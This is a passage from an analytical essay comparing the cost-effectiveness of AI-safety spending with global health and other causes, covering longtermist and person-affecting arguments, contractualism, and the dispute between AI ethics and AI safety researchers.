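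Jones's estimates also implicitly conflict with Shulman and Thornley's view of how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. On Jones's curve, $10 billion, about a three-thousandth of American GDP, would remove roughly 0.01 per cent of the risk, less than a tenth of what the AI programme above needs to break even. Shulman and Thornley expect early spending to do much more, because they estimate that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk, and the easiest work was still undone. That is plausible, since the first few hundred good researchers in a young field probably matter more than the next few hundred. Jones's curve includes almost no such advantage for early spending, but Jones built it to study budgets thousands of times larger.

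### Testing the inputs

Ord reaches his 10 per cent for AI by multiplying two guesses, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley compare this with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent by 2070, and with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent. They admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative they use. In an earlier survey of the same kind, small changes to the wording of the questions had changed the answers implausibly.

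Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes that leave people alive, such as disempowerment. The factor of 5/9 happens to account for these correctly if slightly more than half of AI catastrophes would kill everyone and the rest would kill nobody.

The calculation of benefits uses only the size of the cut in risk, but these probabilities help us judge whether the assumed cut is realistic. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85 per cent per decade, so their cautious cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of it. Their preferred cut of 0.5 points is more than a quarter, which is harder to believe. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3 points per decade. Even if the biological measures eliminated that risk entirely, another 0.2 points would have to come from the $20 billion for AI and nuclear risks. Shulman and Thornley think Ord's pandemic figure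 is too low for this purpose, because it excludes pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. Still, a ratio of 20 requires the programme to work very well.

To defend the cautious figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that are like ours as far as we know, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible, and say that a full defence would need more space than they have. The thought experiment usefully shows how modest the claim is, but provides no evidence that the claim is true.

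The pandemic measures have independent support. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. No comparable AI disaster has happened, so nobody can make the same argument for the AI safety spending, which has much less evidence behind it.

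Later work doesn't fill this gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. Gan compares taking computing power for more safety research from customers with taking it from the work on improving models. In one scenario the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed, with 5 per cent of the computing power going to safety. Giving up 11.5 per cent of the services that customers would otherwise receive over the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts lowers the chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14 per cent. These reductions are large for what customers lose, but Gan assumed the relationship between safety research and risk rather than measuring it. Gan also notes that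 genuine safety research can make AI more capable, in which case some of the spending might bring the danger closer.

Sceptics can dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lower probability makes little difference. They set their risk parameters at 1 per cent to match the views of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist well known for dismissing such fears, and find that a benevolent planner would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But their comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a safe and immensely rich future, which no real budget can do. The planner also plans over an infinite future, so the figure does not isolate what people now alive would pay.

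*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans, and does not consider what incentives the AI would have to help or harm them. If it often had reason to leave us alone, the chance that it kills billions would be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. A lower risk would weaken Jones's argument more than Shulman and Thornley's. Halving the risk hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's case for spending $10 billion, while Jones finds that the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent. Someone who accepts the objection can therefore support a modest AI safety budget but reject one that takes several per cent of GDP.

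### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Longtermists could argue more simply for the same conclusion about public spending, since the loss of all future generations would justify almost any precaution. Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, lowering extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves a million expected lives. If each life is valued at $7 million, a government should be willing to pay $7 trillion for this reduction, more than a fifth of America's annual GDP. The same reduction is worth about $23 million if only Americans alive today are counted.

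Shulman and Thornley call the first of those budgets democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They also tell longtermists not to combine benefits to future generations with the price per life that governments use for road safety, a combination that produces the $7 trillion figure.

Ord disagreed when he commented on a draft. He said that on many moral views, it would be especially bad for our generation to cause extinction, but we need not make unlimited sacrifices to prevent it. One example is the idea, associated with Edmund Burke, that generations form a partnership we have no right to break. Counting people equally whenever they live also need not require vast sacrifices, any more than counting them equally wherever they were born does, because a moral theory can limit the sacrifices it requires. Ord pointed to his advice in *The Precipice*,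 his book on existential risk, to raise world spending on these risks at least a hundredfold and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent of world output.

Thornley replied that the charge of overshooting applies to the argument from enormous future populations, and he accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid it. But he objected that governments can't use those other arguments to decide when to stop spending. A finance ministry needs to know how much risk reduction a billion dollars must buy, and it can't work that out from respect for past and future generations.

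Ord is right about longtermism, because longtermists can accept limits on sacrifice and nearly all of them do. Thornley's point about budgets is also good, though cost-benefit analysis gives a less precise answer to his question than he suggests. An official can use it to calculate what a given reduction in risk is worth, but to find out which AI projects qualify, the official must still guess how much each one reduces the risk.

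Ord also made a more practical objection, that the programme in the draft only just passed the test. If some of its measures are better than average, others must fail, and a government applying the method properly would fund a smaller programme. A government outside the United States would fund much less. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, as Ord recalled, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the programme's benefits to Britain would be about 1/25 as large. Thornley answered that the inputs were deliberately cautious, and he added the less cautious calculation to the chapter. He also suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every country would gain.

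### What only longtermists would buy

Some measures do almost nothing for the present generation. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, which are a poor way to save people alive now, though a longtermist might value them more than any other item in the budget.

A government can pay for refuges without adopting longtermism if its citizens want them. American agencies have sometimes counted what people will pay to honour a moral commitment. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on wheelchair access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think this would pay for extensive refuges. They want longtermists to persuade people to be willing to pay more, and otherwise to press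 governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion could work. In the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the researchers also asked them to imagine a much better future. But answering a survey question costs people nothing, so a better test would be whether they would accept a tax of even $5.

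Shulman and Thornley claim that once refuges are paid for, ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. They argue that the most effective measures, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, already pass a cost-benefit test, and that further measures add less because they overlap with these. In their illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone reduces the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other reduces it by only a further 0.25.

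They expect a longtermist government to spend somewhat less on nuclear war and more on AI and pandemics, and think this would make little difference once the best AI and pandemic work was funded. They do not estimate how large the remaining gap in existential risk would be. Even a tiny gap matters to a strong longtermist, since a hundredth of a percentage point would amount to 10 billion expected lives on the restricted estimate, more than the world's present population. A government that counted only people now alive could therefore reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, and most longtermists could still feel that a great deal was at stake in the difference.

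The claim also depends on which measures fail cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley list several that only a strongly longtermist government would attempt, including building isolated underground colonies and paying researchers large salaries to stop working on dangerous technology. They add that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of cures for diseases. Underground colonies are a marginal part of AI policy, but slowing AI down is one of the main proposals from people worried about misalignment. If slowing AI reduces the risk far more than another billion dollars of safety research would, one of the most effective measures may fail cost-benefit analysis, and longtermist policy could differ greatly from policy based on that analysis.

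Whether the analysis would reject it depends on the odds and on what people lose by waiting. Jones reports that his earlier work found relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A government cannot always avoid the issue by paying for safety and leaving the pace of AI alone. In Gan's model, moving computing power from improving AI to safety delays better models, so choosing how to fund safety research is partly a decision about delay.

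## Whether AI risk still comes first for a donor who counts only living people

A government can fund every safety measure whose benefits exceed its cost, but a donor with a fixed sum has to choose between causes. Shulman and Thornley value an American life at $7 million or more, while the best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. A grant to an AI safety group that saved one living person per million dollars, in expectation, would easily pass a government's cost-benefit test, but it would do about a two-hundredth as much good as spending the same money on malaria nets.

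In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander worked out how much AI safety spending would have to reduce extinction risk to compete with the best global health charities. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives (closer to 8,000 with eight billion people alive). Saving 7,000 people through those charities costs about $30 million. So a donor who counts only living people should prefer AI safety if $30 million lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, a rate of $300 billion per percentage point. Alexander thought $30 million could probably do much better than this, but didn't estimate how much better.

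### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose conclusion Yglesias reported, tested this in August 2022. He counted only current lives and estimated what each cause would cost per human life saved, or per amount of animal welfare he considered equally valuable.

| Cause | Cost per life or equivalent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk |
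| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as cost-effective as global health |
| Pandemics | $1,000 | A published estimate, made about 100 times more optimistic |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | An estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed funding threshold |

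The AI figure starts from an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. Lifland could not tell how many years of spending this meant, or whether "1 per cent" was a percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. He assumed 30 years and a hundredth of the risk, and used Ord's estimate that the existing risk was 10 per cent. On those assumptions, $3 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves an expected 8 million of today's 8 billion people, at $375 each. If 80,000 Hours meant a whole percentage point, the cost would be under $40 per person.

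The pandemic and nuclear figures are even rougher. The published estimate for pandemics implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, but its source described it as conservative, so Lifland took the optimistic end of the range he thought possible. He wanted to assume that nuclear risk was equally easy to reduce. But his nuclear calculation uses $25 billion, a tenth of the published cost of reducing pandemic risk, while his pandemic figure is a hundredth of that cost. If he had treated the two alike, reducing nuclear risk would have cost $125 per life, making it cheaper than reducing AI risk.

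One commenter objected to the figure for existential risk in general, which came from a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction. A funder's willingness to pay that price doesn't show that anyone can deliver the reduction for it. If GiveWell announced that it would fund any charity that saves a life for $500, that wouldn't mean such a charity exists. The commenter also suspected that the proposed price already took future lives into account, which would make it useless for a test that leaves them out. This objection doesn't apply to the AI figure, because 80,000 Hours was trying to estimate an effect, but that figure is still an old guess with two further guesses added.

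The animal welfare figure has a different problem. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so campaigns for better conditions mostly help birds that have not hatched when the donor gives. A donor who counts only people and animals alive now would get almost nothing for the money. Counting future animals could also change the AI figure. Alexander noted in reply to Lifland that a catastrophe that killed everything would end all animal suffering as well as all animal pleasure, and this might even reverse the figure's sign.

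Lifland estimated that AI safety was 12 times as cost-effective as global health. He still described the causes as approximately equal, because for estimates this rough he took "approximately" to mean within a factor of ten to a hundred. He concluded that giving existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people. Yglesias made this conclusion sound less tentative than it was.

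### A much higher price for the same lives

Four years earlier, Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, had reached a far less favourable figure. He started with 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everybody died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed that the risk of extinction over the century is 1 per cent, spread evenly at 0.01 per cent a year, and that spending $1 billion in any one year removes a hundredth of that year's risk.

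Multiplying these together gives about 250,000 years of life for $1 billion, or $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges for the uncertain inputs and got a mean of $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He pointed out that this compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. But malaria nets are far cheaper. If $4,500 saves a child who goes on to live another 60 years, each year of life costs $75, less than a hundredth of Lewis's mean.

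Lewis's inputs imply a cost of about $130,000 per life, roughly 350 times Lifland's figure for AI. Neither counts future people, so the difference comes entirely from their factual assumptions. Lewis assumed the risk from all causes was 1 per cent, while Lifland used 10 per cent for AI alone. Lewis also assumed that removing a hundredth of the risk would take $1 billion a year for a century, against Lifland's $100 million a year for 30 years. Lewis described his numbers as on the conservative side of what people who worked on the far future believed, and said anyone with a person-affecting view who thought the risk was higher or easier to reduce might find the best opportunities in reducing it.

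### When a dollar buys less safety

The next table varies only how much risk a dollar removes. The last column assumes the danger is spread evenly over a century, which roughly doubles the cost because, on average, only about half of today's population would still be alive to be saved.

| Risk reduction per dollar | Cost per present life, if the danger is imminent | Cost per present life, if the danger is spread over a century |
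|---|---|---|
| Lifland's assumption | $375 | about $750 |
| A tenth of it | $3,750 | about $7,500 |
| A hundredth of it | $37,500 | about $75,000 |

With a tenfold fall, AI safety is level with malaria nets if the danger is imminent and clearly behind if it is not. Nets also save mostly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so a donor who counts years of life would switch to nets sooner. For a donor who counts only living people, whether AI safety comes first depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong by more than AI safety's lead over nets.

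A fall of about this size is to be expected, because donors tend to fund the best opportunities first. A commenter on Lifland's comparison, who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours, calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save living people more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. At the time, the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities. The commenter thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, which would make it over 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but that the next might cost $100 billion or more. Since tens or even hundreds of billions were likely to go into this work over the coming decades, a donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion did. This is one reason MacAskill called the agreement between the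 two camps fragile.

Lifland was less sure that the easy work comes first. AI safety has no settled methods, so early money may have no obvious easy projects to use up, and he thought it unclear whether past efforts other than recruiting people had done any net good. The commenter accepted this but guessed that returns are roughly logarithmic from the start, meaning that each doubling of the total budget removes the same amount of risk. On that assumption, the value of an extra dollar halves whenever the budget doubles. If $375 per life is right when the world spends $100 million a year, AI safety stops being cheaper per life than nets once spending reaches $1.2 billion a year, or about $600 million if the danger is spread over a century. A donor therefore needs to know how much others already spend, including AI companies' own spending on safety.

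More recent estimates still disagree. Thornley has said that the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman implies a cost of about $9,000 per present life saved, and that the same money would save about two people through malaria prevention. That figure covers their whole programme, not just the AI part. Someone replied that an AI safety effort as large as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would save living people at $325 each even if it reduced existential risk by only 1 per cent. The $325 figure is right if 1 per cent means one percentage point. If it means 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, the cost rises to $3,250 per life, which removes most of the advantage over malaria prevention.

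### What future people add

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is 100 trillion future lives, or 12,500 for every person alive today. Counting those lives lowers Lifland's cost per life saved from $375 to about 3 cents. If a dollar buys a hundredth as much safety as he assumed, the cost is still only $3. The guesses that decided the comparison with malaria nets would have to be too optimistic by a factor of about 150,000 for nets to save lives as cheaply.

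Alexander seems to rely on something like this too. In his reply to Lifland, he said he had no good answers to many of the cost-effectiveness questions, and that his longtermism, to the extent he held it, depended on the idea that human extinction would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland answered that the original essay hadn't included this, and he was right to think it important. Somebody who believes extinction is worse than the deaths it involves has gone beyond the narrow person-affecting view, and the pitch about you and everyone you know leaves out part of the reason for putting AI first.

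In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad calls an option longtermist if its expected effects on the far future are close to the best available, perhaps at least 90 per cent as good. He calls it *swamping* if its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of anything else the donor could do. If the best option is both, long-term effects have decided the choice. But an option can be best without swamping anything, because it does very well in the short term and nearly as well as possible in the long term. Alexander's case for AI safety depends on its being an option of this kind, with benefits to living people that are enough to make it the best choice.

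Thorstad illustrates swamping with the Space Guard Survey, which since the 1990s has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. He assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and at least 10<sup>13</sup> future lives, and gets a cost of about $7 per future life. This figure is right only if one in a million is the chance for the whole century. Thorstad describes it as the chance of extinction if an asteroid strikes, and says that such strikes happen once in 6,000 centuries. Combining the two chances gives about $42,000 per future life. If we accept one in a million for the century and count only the eight billion people now alive who would die in an extinction, the survey costs nearly $9,000 per life, which is more than malaria nets cost. A longtermist would therefore prefer the survey to the nets, while a person-affecting donor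 would not.

Thorstad doubts that the case for work on AI safety is as good as the case for work on asteroids. Astronomers have records of past impacts and can predict orbits far ahead, while forecasts about rogue AI have much less evidence behind them. Attempts to help can also backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful, and many came to feel that OpenAI was not a strong advocate for safety. By Alexander's arithmetic, that grant needed to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million to match global health charities, and it is hard to say whether it lowered or raised the risk. This doubt weakens the case for AI safety whether or not future people count, since both calculations multiply the number of lives at stake by the same guess about how much a dollar reduces the risk.

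Thorstad has another objection that affects only the longtermist. If existential risk is high and stays high, preventing one catastrophe achieves less than it seems to, because another is likely to follow. Suppose the risk is Ord's one in six in every century. Humanity could then expect to last about five more centuries, during which perhaps 65 billion people would be born at today's birth rate. Counting them as well as the present population would still greatly strengthen the case for AI safety. But if a dollar buys only a hundredth as much safety as Lifland assumed and the danger is spread over a century, AI safety would at best match malaria nets. It regains its overwhelming lead only if we expect the danger to pass and a long, safe future to follow.

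The comparison also leaves out the effects of malaria nets on later generations. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, examine how a change in the size of today's population affects the number of people in the long run. Whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe short of extinction depends on how many children the survivors decide to have, though the usual argument assumes that it would. If the population never returned to its old path, smaller losses of life would also have permanent effects, and so might saving lives with nets. To rank the two causes, a longtermist therefore needs a theory of fertility as well as an estimate of AI risk.

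### Should agreement make us suspicious?

The phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence", which Greaves and MacAskill use about malaria nets, comes from an earlier essay by Lewis. Lewis imagines Oliver, who has argued that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Oliver might be right, but more likely he loves opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

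Lewis argues on statistical grounds that a use of money that is good for one purpose tends to be fairly good for another, but the best use for one is rarely the best for the other. In the same way, people who run fast can often throw far, but the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower, partly because top athletes specialise and partly because so many other people run nearly as fast that one of them probably throws better. Lifland had the same suspicion about the claim that people should work on AI safety whether or not they care about future people.

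*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* replies with ten arguments, which it calls weak, that overlap between the two lists would not be surprising. One is that governments seldom plan more than a few years ahead, so they neglect most of their own citizens' remaining lives as well as the far future. Another is that plans for very long periods become similar. The best plan for the next trillion years is probably also the best for the next hundred billion, and it isn't obvious how much shorter the period can get before the best plan changes. In practice, planners set goals for the next 10 to 25 years, well within the lifetimes of most people now alive. The essay also notes that Ord's estimates imply about a 1 in 600 chance of existential catastrophe each year, some 30 times the average person's chance of dying from malaria.

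A critical commenter replied that even if politicians neglect the next 50 years, the best remedy for that neglect may not be the best one for the next million years. The commenter added that the size of a risk is a poor guide to the cost of reducing it, and expected existential risk to be too hard to reduce to compete with malaria nets if only present lives count. Malaria, for example, is a small danger to the average person but is cheap to prevent in the places where it kills children.

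*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* is more convincing when it argues that a few ways of doing good may be vastly more effective than the rest. Lewis had already accepted that convergence is more likely in that case, since an option that is far ahead on one measure has fewer rivals on another. He had also said that convergence is much less surprising for weaker claims, and "AI safety is very good for present people" is far easier to believe than "AI safety is the best thing for them". The essay admits that its case feels a bit contrived, and suggests that the answer may differ from person to person. An official who can improve a government's disaster planning might do so whether or not they care about the far future, but a programmer's choice between AI safety research and earning money to give away might depend on whether they care about it.

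### Adding up small chances

All the figures so far add together tiny benefits to billions of people, and someone who counts only the living may object to this too. According to contractualism, a theory most closely associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. On this view, we should compare people's claims one at a time, and a great many weak claims do not add up to a strong one.

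Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author applied this to charity in a post for Rethink Priorities. In one example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and you can remove either Amy's danger or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average, compared with half a life for helping Amy. The contractualist probably helps Amy, because her claim is much stronger than anyone else's. Fischer and his co-author argue that, for the same reason, donors should buy malaria nets, which greatly help some very poor people, before they try to reduce everyone's risk of extinction by a tiny amount.

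In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it raises each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran thinks nobody could refuse to rescue a dying person in order to avoid so small a risk to themselves, and she concludes that the claims of the 100 million are too weak to count against those of the ten patients. She aims the argument at longtermism, but the people in the example are alive now, so it applies equally to a donor who counts only living people.

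Curran argues that concern for the people who will actually die, whoever they turn out to be, does not justify funding the research instead of treating the ten patients, even though death is as bad for them as for the patients. An AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none, so if the philanthropist funds the research, by far the most likely result is that ten patients die and nobody is saved. Curran agrees that the research would be justified if the 100 million faced independent dangers, because it would then almost certainly save about 50 of them. She adds that starting from a higher risk would not change her conclusion, because what matters is how much a donation lowers the risk.

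Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety beats global health even for a contractualist if an AI catastrophe is likely enough to kill people now alive and we can reduce that risk enough. Whether we can depends on whose spending we are judging. On Lifland's figures, a $3 billion programme lowers every living person's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. Spending $4,500 on nets gives each recipient the same benefit if it protects a thousand people and saves one of them. But a $4,500 gift to AI safety lowers each person's risk by less than two in a billion. Scale matters because extra money for AI safety increases each person's benefit, while extra money for nets extends the same benefit to more people. A contractualist who judges every gift separately would therefore send a small donation to malaria nets, even if they would approve of a government or large foundation paying for the whole AI programme.

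## Whether present-day AI harms and future catastrophe call for the same work

A donor who counts only living people could also pay for work on the harms AI already causes. Some hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men, police forces run face recognition on passers-by, fraudsters clone the voices of their victims' relatives, and some translators and illustrators have lost work. Researchers who study such harms usually call their field AI ethics, and many think talk of extinction makes their job harder.

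Their disagreement with AI safety researchers isn't about which people count, since someone can ignore future generations and still think AI safety is the wrong way to help the living.

### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of language models. Its four authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are real and present, and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They thought the letter drew attention away from those harms towards imaginary digital minds. Another of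 the four, Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the response from the editors of *Nature*, who urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

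Critics also complain about money and influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and to a fellowship it paid for in the office of a senator who helped lead the US Senate's work on AI. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory software, by contrast, costs a company money this year. The blog post *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who noticed that the heads of rival AI companies were happy to speak together about extinction but much less willing to discuss the harm their products were already doing.

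Müller and Spielkamp's deeper objection is that if you multiply even a small probability by all future generations, the result outweighs any present injustice. Counting only present people removes most of this effect, but Nanda's 80 million expected deaths would still outweigh most present harms. Müller and Spielkamp believe that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so they have reason to object to Nanda's calculation as well as to Greaves and MacAskill's.

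### What the two sides both want

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He had expected such demands from both sides, and says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about extinction, who considers bias and discrimination a less serious threat but says people need to confront them urgently.

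Häggström thinks the main issue is whether the existential risk is real. If it is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, the money should go elsewhere. He's right that this matters most, and that a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. But where the next million dollars should go also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

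*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the theory that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that distract from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from harms their companies are causing. This criticism is about who writes the rules, and many people who fear an AI takeover would agree with it.

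Both groups want outsiders to hold AI companies to account. The pause letter called for independent audits and for companies to be liable when their AI causes harm. Its critics at DAIR wanted regulators to focus on transparency and accountability, and also endorsed some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to help people tell real images and text from synthetic ones. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea for such cases, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the principles behind it, as judges do when they reach the same verdict for different reasons.

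### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

The usual names for the two camps make them look further apart than they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to answer four separate questions about a harm:

- **Capability:** could today's AI cause it, or would it take a much more advanced system?
- **Impact:** do its effects come soon or much later?
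- **Certainty:** how well do we understand it?
- **Extremity:** how large could it be?

Even a single definition can switch between them. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. The table applies the four questions to some examples. Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss the privacy case, but the answers in the table are not theirs.

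| Harm | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects women | Today's AI | Now | High | Thousands of people |
| Data collection wears away people's expectation of privacy | Today's AI | Over decades | Medium | Whole societies |
| AI agents break into a company's computers | Today's AI | Now | High | A few companies so far |
| A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2035 | Far beyond today's | Within ten years | Low | Everyone |

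The hiring case and the break-in are near-term in every sense. The takeover is long-term in the capability it requires but would happen within a few decades. Häggström wants to abandon the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts expect the dangerous systems within a decade. In the privacy case, existing technology causes the harm, but the effects may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such problems because they belong to neither camp.

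The labels also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and so did not consider it a threat. Two researchers replied that Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never claimed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed mainly about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet. Andrew Ng, another AI scientist, made a similar objection when he compared fearing advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

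Evidence could in principle resolve doubts like Ng's. People who share them should change their minds if AI develops quickly and safety research produces results. But others work on present harms because they believe we should help the worst-off first. They can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still hold this view, so better forecasts might not change their minds.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

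Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran their three experiments on whether extinction talk distracts people from present harms. They showed some participants five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

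The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
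|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If warnings about extinction distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only one figure is, May's fall of 0.42 points in how much impact people thought immediate harms would have. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), so it deserves to be taken seriously, but the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they rule out a fall as large as May's, at least among Americans.

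*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that a few headlines make people care less about immediate harms, but the critics are also worried about ministries, foundations and parliaments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A survey participant can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another, whereas a legislature has limited days in session and a foundation has a fixed sum to give away.

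Whether one field loses money when the other gains depends on how fast the total grows. A research council might spend £10 million a year on the social effects of AI, £8 million of it on present harms and £2 million on catastrophe. If catastrophe's share rose to half and the total stayed the same, work on present harms would lose £3 million. It would lose nothing if the total rose to £16 million, and would gain if the total rose further.

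Häggström describes a 2023 analysis that found attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially after that spring's warnings about extinction. This is mild evidence that the warnings did not crowd out AI ethics, but GPT-4 had also just come out, and a powerful new product draws attention to AI in general. Without the warnings, AI ethics might have grown faster or more slowly.

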